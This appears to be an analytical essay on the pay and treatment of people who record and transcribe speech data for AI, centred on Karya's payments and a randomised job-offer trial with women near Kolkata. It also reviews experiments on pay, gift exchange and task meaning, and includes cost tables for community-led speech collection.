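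Speakers can earn royalties only if people have to pay for the data, and some of Karya's largest projects give it away. Karya recruited nearly 48,000 contributors for Vaani, the Indian speech project that limited each speaker to 15 minutes. That equals more than a third of everyone who had joined Karya by January 2026. Karya reports that the dataset is now open. A funder who requires open data may do a lot for a language but also removes the speakers' chance of a second payment.

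TIME calls the arrangement "de-facto ownership" by the workers. They share in the income as owners would, but ownership normally also includes a say in who may use a thing. If a company bought the tuberculosis recordings to build software that monitors phone calls, Chandrika would get her share of the price under the rule TIME describes, but she would have no vote on the sale. Te Hiku's station, by contrast, could refuse a buyer but didn't promise its volunteers a share of any sale.

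In at least one project, which collected more than 1,000 Indigenous recipes from east and northeast India, Karya both paid contributors and credited them by name. Few microtask projects do this, though people are probably more willing to be named for a family recipe than for a set of sentences about tuberculosis.

### About $22 a person

By July 2026, Karya had distributed $4.42 million in wages and had onboarded more than 200,000 workers, meaning that it had registered them on the platform. Dividing one by the other gives the most that the average could be:

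$4,420,000 / 200,000 = $22.10 per person

The average worker may have earned more than this, because some people who registered may never have done a task. If half of them had worked, the average would be about $44, and if a quarter had, it would be about $88. Karya could settle this by publishing how many people it has ever paid.

The same calculation gave about $27 in 2023 and about $24 in January 2026. Karya may be signing people up faster than it can find work for them, which would fit Chopra's account of the shortage. Karya's own analysis of its top 1% of earners also supports this explanation. Karya concluded that they differ from other workers in having continuous work and moving on to better-paid tasks, but not in education.

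Karya also reports that it raised workers' annual income by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, and women's by 35%, based on earlier incomes that workers reported themselves. These percentages are hard to interpret because Karya says 72% of workers had no income of their own before joining, and a percentage rise from zero is undefined. Karya may have excluded those workers or used household income instead. The published total doesn't account for earnings that workers gave up to use the app, though that loss would be small for someone without a job.

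Karya describes itself more modestly in its 2025 report, as "helpful for most of our workers and consequential for some of them". That seems fair. A sum of $22 or even $88 can pay for schoolbooks or part of a phone, and Darshan Tambat, a chemistry student in Maharashtra, used the $535 he earned over two years for semester fees and a better phone. Karya chose the workers it profiles, so their stories are good evidence of what the money can do but not of what most workers receive.

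In 2023, Chopra hoped Karya would reach 100 million people by 2030. Its target for India is now to pay $100 million in wages by that year. To meet it, Karya would have to pay about $21 million a year from July 2026, roughly eight times the pace of its record half-year in 2025. It would need far more clients, many of which would have to keep buying human recordings and judgements while AI takes over the simpler labelling.

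### An early comparison in Marathi

Before Karya became independent, its founders had to find out whether people with little money or digital experience could record usable speech. For *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers*, Abraham, Goel and colleagues (2020) collected 109 hours of Marathi from 36 people, an average of about three hours each. The speakers were low-income villagers, low-income city residents, and university students.

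Researchers usually hired students for this work. Abraham and colleagues found that low-income speakers' recordings were comparable in quality to students', and concluded that collecting speech from them was practical. Recording only students is easier but unsuitable for many purposes, because students in a city often speak a different dialect from the villagers who might call a health line, and software trained on the students may not recognize the villagers' speech.

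With so few speakers, one very careful or very careless reader could noticeably change a group's result. Chopra and Seshadri, who co-wrote the paper, also had an obvious interest in the answer. Still, the finding is plausible, because reading a sentence aloud in one's own language depends more on literacy and a quiet place than on a degree. The study compared groups of speakers, so it did not test whether paying them more would have improved the recordings.

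### The trial in West Bengal

*Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2025) provides much stronger evidence about the workers. It examines whether women without paid work would take a speech job, which features of the job mattered to them, and what happened afterwards.

The trial covered 1,670 households in eight areas in and around Kolkata. Each household included a woman who could read and speak Hindi or Bangla, had access to an Android phone and was outside the labour force. Recruiters went door to door to families who already knew a local charity, the Calcutta Foundation. The recruiters didn't mention jobs, because that would have attracted women who were already looking for work.

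The women were 30 years old on average, and 69% had never worked for pay. Only 36% said they would have the final say over taking a job, and most of the others said their husbands would. Average household income was 11,791 rupees (about $142) a month, and almost every woman had attended school. Their families were lower-middle-income, so the results may not apply to the poorest villagers, whom Karya asks its partner charities to find.

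The researchers offered jobs to 1,250 randomly chosen women and used the other 420 as a control group. Each job lasted a month and supplied 1,000 tasks a week on Karya's app. Each week, a woman had 700 phone or computer commands to read aloud, such as a request to set an alarm, 150 sentences to read backwards, 140 sentences to find in a paragraph and read aloud, and ten open questions to answer.

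The job offers differed in three ways: whether a woman worked at home or in a nearby office, whether she could choose her hours, and whether her children could be with her. In the home jobs, the researchers enforced fixed hours by having the app open only during a three-hour slot that the woman had chosen in advance. They enforced the rule against having children present by withholding payment for any clip in which a checker heard a child.

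Everyone in the trial earned the same rate per task, and nobody was randomly given a royalty, a share in the recordings or a longer relationship with the companies that use them. The trial therefore tested job offers and working conditions, but not Karya's other promises.

| Place of work | Own choice of hours | Children allowed | Women who started work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Yes | Yes | 47.9% |
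| Home | No | Yes | 45.6% |
| Home | Yes | No | 28.6% |
| Home | No | No | 29.2% |
| Office | Within opening hours | No | 14.6% |

Only about 15% of women started the office job, even though the office was a walk or a short ride away, the researchers refunded fares, and all the staff were women. About 48% started the most flexible home job. Roughly half of that 33-point difference came from being able to work at home, and the other half from being able to look after children while working.

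Letting the women choose their hours, which platforms often advertise as their main attraction, made almost no difference. Flexible hours clearly mattered to Joseph, the musician on Mechanical Turk who fitted tasks around performances, but these women could set aside a regular three hours a day. A project that wants to record more women might gain more by letting them look after their children while they work than by letting them choose their hours.

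Karya's website describes this result as a threefold rise in women taking "formal jobs". The word "formal" is misleading, since the jobs lasted a month and paid by the piece. The rise is real, though, and large compared with the effect of pay in a related experiment that two of the researchers ran in Mumbai. There, raising the monthly wage offer from 5,000 to 24,000 rupees increased the share of women taking a job by only 7 percentage points.

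*Learning from Job Offers About Labor Supply Constraints*, a short companion paper by the same researchers, reports that 42% of the women in the job groups had said yes to a job in the first survey but didn't start it when the offer came. The researchers suspect that many learned only then that their husbands or in-laws objected. Surveys that find enthusiasm for data work in poor communities may therefore overstate how many people will be able to do it.

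### Surprise upgrades

If people who record at home are slower than those who record in an office, working at home may slow people down, or home jobs may attract slower people. To separate these explanations, Ho and colleagues waited until the women had accepted or refused their job offers, then randomly picked half of those with any of the four less flexible offers and gave them the most flexible job instead.

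Suppose three of the women are Asha, Rina and Mita. Asha and Rina both accept the office job. Asha goes to the office, but Rina receives a surprise upgrade and works at home. Chance alone decides who gets the upgrade, so a difference between many women like Asha and many like Rina must come from the place of work. Mita is offered the home job from the start and accepts it. She and Rina work under the same conditions, but only Rina has shown that she would work in an office. Comparing many women like Rina with many like Mita therefore shows whether the promise of home working attracts a different kind of worker.

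Women worked faster and more accurately in the office. They took 25.1 seconds per task on average there, while upgraded women took about five seconds longer, a slowdown of 20%. Upgraded women were also 4% less accurate than the office average of 1.82, on a scale where 2 is a perfect recording.

The loss of accuracy came from the harder tasks, on which home workers scored about 12% lower. On simple sentences, there was no clear difference. The harder tasks included backwards reading, which the researchers added only to make the women concentrate and which a company building a voice assistant doesn't need. A company buying ordinary read speech could therefore expect nearly the same accuracy from women working at home as from women working in an office.

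Because the job paid by the task, a woman who took 20% longer over each one earned about 17% less per hour. Interruptions probably slowed the women down. Home workers recorded in stretches about ten minutes shorter, and everyone was slower and made more mistakes at the start of a stretch. An employer who paid by the hour would have borne this cost and might have had a reason to reduce it, for example by letting women record in longer sessions while someone else watched the children.

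The second comparison found no significant difference between women like Rina and women like Mita. The two groups overlap slightly, because about three in ten of the women who accepted the home job would have accepted the office job too, as estimated from the take-up rates. The speed comparison uses nearly 228,000 recorded tasks, but 15% of the 415 women with office offers is only about 60 people, so the 20% figure is less precise than the number of recordings suggests.

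### What an hour of recording paid

Each task in the trial paid up to 1 rupee, depending on its quality. A woman who completed all 4,000 tasks perfectly would have made 4,000 rupees, or about $50, which was roughly a third of an average household's income for the month. Ho and colleagues don't report what the women earned on average, or what they earned per hour. Their figures for speed do put a ceiling on the hourly rate:

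Office: 3,600 seconds / 25.1 seconds per task × 1 rupee = 143 rupees

At home, where tasks took about 30.2 seconds, workers could earn at most 119 rupees an hour. At the researchers' exchange rate, the office and home maximums were about $1.80 and $1.50. Actual hourly pay was lower, because the timing excluded gaps between tasks and not every recording earned the full rupee. If pay fell in proportion to the checkers' scores, the office workers made about 130 rupees an hour and the home workers about 104.

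An April 2024 version of *Bringing Work Home* mentions about 12 hours of work a week, which would put pay at only 83 rupees an hour. The 2025 version specifies that even very slow workers could finish in that time, so 83 rupees is closer to the bottom of the pay range than the middle.

All of these rates are far below $5 an hour. The work TIME saw in Karnataka is the best comparison because it also involved reading sentences on Karya's app.

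| Work | Pay per task | Time per task | Pay per hour of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis project, before bonus | About 2 rupees | About 17 seconds | About 430 rupees ($5.20) |
| Tuberculosis project, with bonus | About 3 rupees | About 17 seconds | About 640 rupees ($7.80) |
| Trial, office | Up to 1 rupee | 25.1 seconds | Up to 143 rupees ($1.80) |
| Trial, home | Up to 1 rupee | 30.2 seconds | Up to 119 rupees ($1.50) |

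The trial's harder tasks explain only a little of this gap. Without them, a woman in the office would have needed roughly 20 seconds per sentence and could have made 180 rupees an hour, or $2.25. Timing may explain more, since the trial began in April 2022 and the tuberculosis recordings date from April 2023. Karya may have raised its rates or introduced the minimum in between.

The researchers report that the platform set the pay rate for their experiment, that other workers on the platform got the same rate for the same work, and that it was close to what Indian job sites advertised for data annotators. The trial therefore shows how women responded to ordinary pay for this kind of work, but there is no comparable test of Karya's promise of much better pay.

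The trial's rate was still good by some local standards. TIME put $5 an hour at nearly 20 times India's minimum wage, which implies a minimum of about 25 cents an hour. The home workers could make up to six times that minimum, and could earn in three hours what Kanakaraj made in a day in the fields. The women earned much less than Karya has advertised, but probably more than they could have earned in many other jobs if their families had let them take one.

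### A second job offer

Two to three months after the first jobs ended, the researchers offered the women another job, again chosen at random. This time, some of the offers were for sewing masks or making jewellery. The researchers wanted to know whether a month of easy-to-accept work at home would prepare women for less convenient work.

A more flexible first offer seems to have helped a little. Women whose first offer had been more flexible than their second were about 5 percentage points more likely to start the second job than the control group, which had received no first offer. For office jobs, the increase was 8 points, from 19% to about 27%. The effect was clearest among women who had never worked for pay. The overall result is encouraging but uncertain, because chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20 if the first offer had no effect.

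Women's views on work and family also shifted slightly. The researchers combined answers to questions such as whether a man should have the final word at home into a score. Women with a job offer moved 0.05 standard deviations in the less traditional direction, which would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 women by about two places. Among the more traditional half of the women, the change was 0.12 standard deviations, or about five places. Some may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted to hear, though the women without offers would have felt some of the same pressure.

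In families with a job offer, 67% of children said their father had helped with cooking, cleaning or laundry in the past month, compared with 58% in the control group. The job offers had no measurable effect on women's say in household decisions, or on how happy or worried they felt. The offers did make women more likely to feel that their talents were being used. When asked about this, more than a quarter of the control group answered "not at all".

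Ho and colleagues think the change in attitudes helps to explain why more women took the second job, but they also suggest, more simply, that after a month the women knew this employer really paid. That matters where people have learned to expect fraud, as Kanakaraj did. If trust was the cause, the benefit came from dealing with the same organisation twice, and a woman who did one task each for 50 anonymous requesters might not have gained it. This is about the closest the trial comes to the reciprocity critique, but the researchers couldn't test the trust explanation because both rounds of offers came from the same team.

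In *Bringing Work Home*, an Ideas for India article for a general audience, they also warn that home jobs, if they lasted longer, could trap women in work that pays less. The trial and the Mumbai experiment together suggest how this could happen, because women accepted or refused these jobs mostly based on where they could do them, and higher pay changed few of their decisions. An employer could therefore cut wages to make up for slower work at home, as Ho and colleagues point out, and lose few workers. Women who can only work at home have little chance of bargaining for more, so they have the most to gain from a guaranteed minimum that a platform actually pays.

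## Do higher pay and closer relationships produce better data, and at what cost?

An employer who can cut wages without losing workers has little selfish reason to pay more, unless better pay improves the work. People can deserve fair pay even if it doesn't improve their recordings, but requesters would be easier to persuade if treating people well also gave them better data.

### Gift exchange

Economists have two explanations for why paying above the market rate might be profitable. One is that people with unusually good jobs work hard to keep them, but that motive is weak for someone who records for 15 minutes and never hears from the requester again. The other is gift exchange, which George Akerlof applied to jobs in 1982. In this explanation, workers who see generous pay as a gift work harder in return, even when they don't expect to work for the employer again.

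Suppose a transcriber usually earns $3 an hour and a health charity offers her $4. She may replay an unclear word instead of guessing if she sees the extra dollar as a kindness, but she may work as usual if she sees $4 as simply the price of the job.

When workers respond to generosity with more effort, economists call it reciprocity, but they mean much less by the term than critics of platforms do. The exchange can consist of a single bonus. It doesn't require shared control, obligations that last after the job ends, or any benefit to the speaker's community. Experiments on gift exchange can show whether generosity increases individual effort, but not whether it serves a community's collective interest.

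### More money brings more work

The sociologist Duncan Watts and a colleague at Yahoo Research paid people online to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order, which is hard when traffic is slow. The Penn Gazette reports that they assigned people to three levels of pay without telling them. People on higher pay did more work but were not measurably more accurate, and those who were already doing badly turned in more bad work.

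Novotney and Callison-Burch, in *Cheap, Fast and Good Enough*, found something similar with language data. They cut English telephone conversations into five-second clips and paid Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe them in batches of ten. Measured against professional transcripts, the workers' transcripts had a word error rate of 17% at 20 cents a batch, 17% at 10 cents, and 18% at 5 cents, though a few workers complained about the pay.

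The researchers then bought transcripts of 20 hours of speech at the lowest price, about $5 per hour of audio, while commercial services charged $90 to $150. Each minute of speech took about 11 minutes to transcribe, so the workers earned roughly 45 cents an hour. Their error rate on this larger set was 23%. Even so, a speech recogniser trained on their transcripts had a word error rate of 42%, only slightly worse than the 39.5% for one trained on professional transcripts.

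Buying more cheap transcripts also improved the recogniser more than improving the existing ones. Its error rate was 37.6% after training on 60 hours of audio transcribed once, and 40.9% after training on 20 hours transcribed three times, by different workers, with only the best transcript of each clip kept.

In these results, the lowest pay gave the requester the best value, at the workers' expense. The speech recognisers of the time made so many mistakes that poor transcripts added relatively few. Poor transcripts may do more harm to a modern system that gets nearly every word right.

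Cheap transcripts were also much harder to get outside English. For Korean, the researchers had to pay 20 cents a batch to attract anyone, and got only three hours of transcripts in five weeks. With few speakers, a requester can't make up for poor transcripts by ordering three times as many.

Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that bonuses for good work raise quality only when extra effort can improve the result. Transcribing a mumbled phone call is probably such a task, because a worker can listen again. Bonuses are less likely to improve recordings of sentences read aloud, since effort can't remove traffic noise. A quiet room might help more. High pay can also attract people who can't do the work, as happened with the $1 Urdu translations.

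### A surprise dollar

Most earlier tests of gift exchange compared workers who received a surprise raise with workers who didn't, so they couldn't separate the effect of the surprise from that of the higher pay. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016), in *When 3+1 > 4*, added a third group to do this. They invited 540 people from the freelance site oDesk to do a single four-hour job, typing the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated software. One group accepted the job at $3 an hour and another at $4. The third accepted it at $3, then received a message saying the budget was bigger than expected and they would earn $4.

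The researchers analysed the results of 230 workers. People hired at $4 typed no more words correctly than people hired at $3. People who received the surprise dollar typed 146 more than either of the other groups, an increase of 20%, and kept up the pace for all four hours. The gift made them faster without changing the proportion of words they typed correctly.

The raise increased pay by a third and output by a fifth, so each correct word cost about 11% more than at $3. Among workers with below-average past wages, output rose by 54%, which made each word about 13% cheaper. This group was small, though, and its response did not differ significantly from that of workers with higher past wages. Most workers had previously earned far less than $3 an hour, so even the lowest offer may have felt generous.

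A fair wage advertised from the start is more like the $4 offer than the surprise dollar. It lets people compare jobs and turn down bad ones, but on this evidence it may not make them work any harder. A requester could get more work by advertising $3 and hiding the fourth dollar, but that would not be fair to workers. A royalty arrives after the work is finished, so it can't improve the first set of recordings unless people expect it, though it might make them more willing to record a second.

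In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) found weaker effects in larger experiments. They hired 446 people to stuff envelopes, mostly for charities. Some charities unexpectedly raised the pay from $7 to $14 a batch, and others gave workers a gift-wrapped thermos. Neither gift made people measurably faster.

Gifts did make people more willing to do extra work. In an online experiment, DellaVigna and his co-researchers paid 2,000 people $1.60 to check 40 postal addresses, then asked whether they would check up to 20 more. With no further pay, people checked an average of 3.8. An unexpected 40 cents beforehand raised this by 1.9 addresses, while an offer of one cent per address raised the average to 8.4. The cost of each additional address was:

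Gift: 40 cents / 1.9 = 21 cents

Piece rate: 8.4 cents / (8.4 − 3.8) = 1.8 cents

So a requester who wants more work would do much better to pay for it directly than to rely on gratitude. DellaVigna and colleagues say they didn't study feelings that develop through repeated dealings between workers and employers. Workers in both their study and the oDesk study knew the jobs were temporary, so neither study tests what happens when people know and trust a requester.

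### Telling workers what the work is for

Some contributors never learn what their work is for. To test whether this matters, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images for *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*. They thanked one group and explained that the work would help researchers identify tumour cells. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest". They gave a third group the same instructions as the second but told them that the labels would be discarded.

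Of the workers who knew the purpose of the task, 80.6% labelled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those who didn't and 72.3% of those who expected their work to be thrown away. Knowing the purpose also made workers about 23% more likely to label five or more images. It had no clear effect on accuracy, but workers who expected their labels to be discarded found about 7% fewer cells.

Telling speakers how a project will use their recordings therefore seems worthwhile even if the requester cares only about the data. The explanation takes a sentence or two, and the requester can give it on an ordinary platform without building a lasting relationship with the speakers.

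A good cause can also get people to accept less money. Chandler and Kapelner paid workers 10 cents for labeling the first image, 9 for the second, and so on down to 2 cents. Workers who knew the purpose kept going longer as the rate fell, and earned an average of $1.34 an hour, 6 cents less than workers who didn't know it. The images were look-alikes edited in Photoshop, so the workers were responding to what the researchers told them, whether or not their labels helped any patient.

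Saving one's own language is probably a stronger motive than helping an unknown cancer researcher. Appealing to that motive may bring a project more recordings, but it may also make underpaying people easier. The dataset builders who were told that helping their language community should be reward enough made roughly this complaint.

### Four ways a relationship could improve the data

Extra effort is only one possible benefit of a good relationship. Contributors who know a project could also speak more naturally, advise on spelling, stay until the work is finished and help it find speakers whom marketplaces miss. The evidence for these benefits varies a lot.

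The best evidence that higher pay and closer relationships help is in finding speakers. When Korean transcripts were arriving slowly, Novotney and Callison-Burch offered anyone who referred a transcriber a bonus worth 25% of the transcriber's earnings. Two people recruited this way did more than 80% of the work.

Personal contacts also mattered in World Wide Dishes, a volunteer project that collected descriptions and photographs of food from around the world. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Human Labour of Data Work* that the project relied on community ambassadors, who recruited people from their own regions and helped them contribute. One ambassador kept posting on social media with disappointing results, then wrote to people individually. Another noticed that the Nigerian entries included few Hausa dishes, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website. Neither project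 compared personal recruitment with advertising in a randomised trial, but both tried impersonal recruitment first and saw what changed when they approached people personally.

People may speak more naturally to someone they know, which is one reason the Aboriginal English project uses Nyungar fieldworkers. The experiments on pay can't test this because they didn't record speech. A project could test it by showing speakers the same picture and randomly assigning each of them a neighbour or a stranger as interviewer. Researchers could then compare how often each group used local words and grammar, and train a speech recogniser on each set of recordings.

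Spelling decisions measurably affect the data, but it is hard to credit closer relationships for that effect. Even in English, Novotney and Callison-Burch found transcripts that differed only because one worker had written "geez" and another "jeez". In a language without a standard spelling, two careful transcribers could disagree in almost every sentence. Te Hiku's specialists rejected a speech recogniser that handled the northern "wh" badly, and the corrected version also had a lower word error rate. But outside linguists who knew the dialect might have noticed the same fault without a continuing relationship with its speakers.

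Fewer withdrawals is the hardest benefit to measure. People may stop recording early, or later ask the project to delete their data. The small rise in second-job take-up in the West Bengal trial is weak evidence that a familiar employer keeps people involved. The one-off jobs on Mechanical Turk and oDesk ended too soon to show whether workers would later want to withdraw their data. A close relationship might even increase deletion requests, because people would know whom to ask. If a platform gets no such requests, its speakers may be satisfied, or they may not know they can object.

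### What a transcribed hour costs

The cost of treating people better depends on how a project spends its money. Suppose a team wants 100 usable hours of unscripted speech with transcripts. An estimate can start from the Kenyan speech project's rates, but it also needs three assumptions: the $38 transcription rate applies to an hour of audio, reviewing that audio takes two hours, and a full-time community lead earns $1,000 a month for a year.

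| Item | Basis | Cost per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | $16 per validated hour | $16 |
| Recruitment | One payment of 700 shillings | $5 |
| Transcription | $38 per hour of audio | $38 |
| Checking | Two hours at $27 | $54 |
| Community lead | $12,000 over 100 hours | $120 |
| **Total** | | **$233** |

The total leaves out software, phones, taxes and researchers' salaries. It changes as follows when pay doubles:

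| Whose pay doubles | New total | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | $249 | 7% |
| Transcribers | $271 | 16% |
| Speakers and transcribers | $287 | 23% |
| Everyone | $466 | 100% |

Speakers' pay is such a small part of the budget that doubling it adds only 7% to the total. Without a community lead, the total would be $113, and doubling speakers' pay would still add just 14%. A project that covers the other costs in the table would find it hard to argue that higher pay for speakers is unaffordable.

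Paying transcribers properly costs more. At the Bambara project's pace of 17 hours' work per hour of speech, raising their pay from about $2 to $5 an hour would bring transcription to $85 and the total to $280 for each hour of speech. If the Kenyan project's $38 was instead paid per hour of work, transcription at the Bambara pace would cost $646 and the total would be $841. Doubling the speakers' pay would then add only 2% to the total.

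Helping speakers make better recordings can raise their hourly earnings without raising the rate paid per validated hour. Rejection rates for unscripted speech in the Kenyan project ranged from 6% to 17%. If lending people a quiet room cut rejections from 17% to 6%, speakers would earn about 13% more for each hour they recorded. The room would be an extra cost.

The community lead is the most expensive item. With the same $23,300, a project without one could collect about 206 hours instead of 100. If the requester cares only about the software, the lead is worth hiring only if the 100 hours are as useful as the 206. That could easily be true for a language whose speakers would never answer an online advertisement, but it is less likely for a widely spoken language with plenty of willing speakers. In that case, the argument for a lead would have to rest on what the project owes the community.

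### Participation against scale

A larger project can spread the lead's salary over more recordings, but the lead then has less time for each speaker. The next table assumes that speakers contribute an average of 39 minutes, as they did in Kenya, and that the lead works 160 hours a month.

| Usable hours | Speakers | Lead's cost per usable hour | Lead's time per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 154 | $120 | 12.5 hours |
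| 500 | 769 | $24 | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 4,615 | $4 | 25 minutes |

At 3,000 hours, the lead costs almost nothing per hour of speech but has only 25 minutes a year for each person, enough to explain the task and answer a question or two. The largest project would need 30 leads and $360,000 to give everyone the same attention as in the smallest. Dealing with an association of speakers would take less time, though individuals would still need help when a recording or payment went wrong.

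Participation also makes a project less uniform. A company collecting data in 300 languages wants the same instructions, consent form and file format everywhere so that it can check and combine the results. If each community can change the questions or refuse a topic, the recordings may suit local people better but be harder to combine.

World Wide Dishes took months of preparation before its one-month campaign in April 2024. More than 170 ambassadors and contributors took part, and the project collected 765 dishes from 106 countries, fewer than five per person. Hall and colleagues conclude that the process produced high-quality data but was "slow, iterative, and very hard to scale".

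The ambassadors held focus groups before the campaign, and contributors suggested questions the organisers wouldn't have thought of, such as what utensils people use. During testing, they warned that people could read the translated consent form but not understand it, so the team wrote a shorter one. They ran office hours, set up WhatsApp groups and filled in the form for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who couldn't get online. Many contributors uploaded pictures from the internet without realising the project couldn't republish them. The team had to explain the rules and delete pictures with no clear licence, so the published collection was smaller than they had hoped.

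Nobody compared the collection with one made by paid workers following fixed instructions, so the judgement about quality is the organisers' own. Coverage was also uneven, with four people supplying all 85 Algerian dishes and one person supplying all 33 from the Philippines. The contributors were unpaid, so the project is not evidence that participation is cheap. The organisers say they would have preferred to pay them but had no money, and some ambassadors were reluctant to ask friends and relatives to work unpaid. Food descriptions also differ from speech, though the problems with consent, internet access and trust would arise in collecting either.

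Another project could save money by reusing the short consent form and the website that works on slow phone connections, but trust is much harder to copy. One ambassador had run free classes in Lagos for more than six years, and thought this was why people trusted the ambassador not to take advantage of them. A new project in another city couldn't get that kind of history by spending more.

Hall and colleagues cite Masakhane and Aya as evidence that community projects can grow. Aya, a text collection organised by the AI company Cohere, had collaborators in 119 countries and produced 513 million items in 114 languages. Volunteers couldn't have written that many by hand, so most of the items must have come from software or existing text. Aya is better evidence that many people will join a project than that each of them can have a real say in it.

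Many small projects could give people more say than one large one, but they may duplicate one another's work. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues examined 36 studies, nine of which used crowdsourcing, in *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024, updated 2026). They found that few studies released their data or models, so new projects largely had to repeat earlier work. A shared collection would save money, though each community would have to agree to its terms.

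The review also found "little guidance" on which ways of paying contributors and settling disagreements between annotators work best at scale. Issaka and colleagues searched four databases using English terms and focused on text, so they may have missed useful evidence from work on speech or from other countries. But a team planning a project in Ghana would find little in those 36 studies to help it choose between a higher rate, a surprise bonus and a salaried local lead.

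A team could start to fill this gap during ordinary data collection. If 500 speakers each recorded 39 minutes at the Kenyan rate, doubling the pay of a randomly chosen half would cost about $2,600. The team could then compare how much usable speech each group recorded, how many people finished and how many returned for another project. After the comparison, it could give the other half the same raise for another $2,600.
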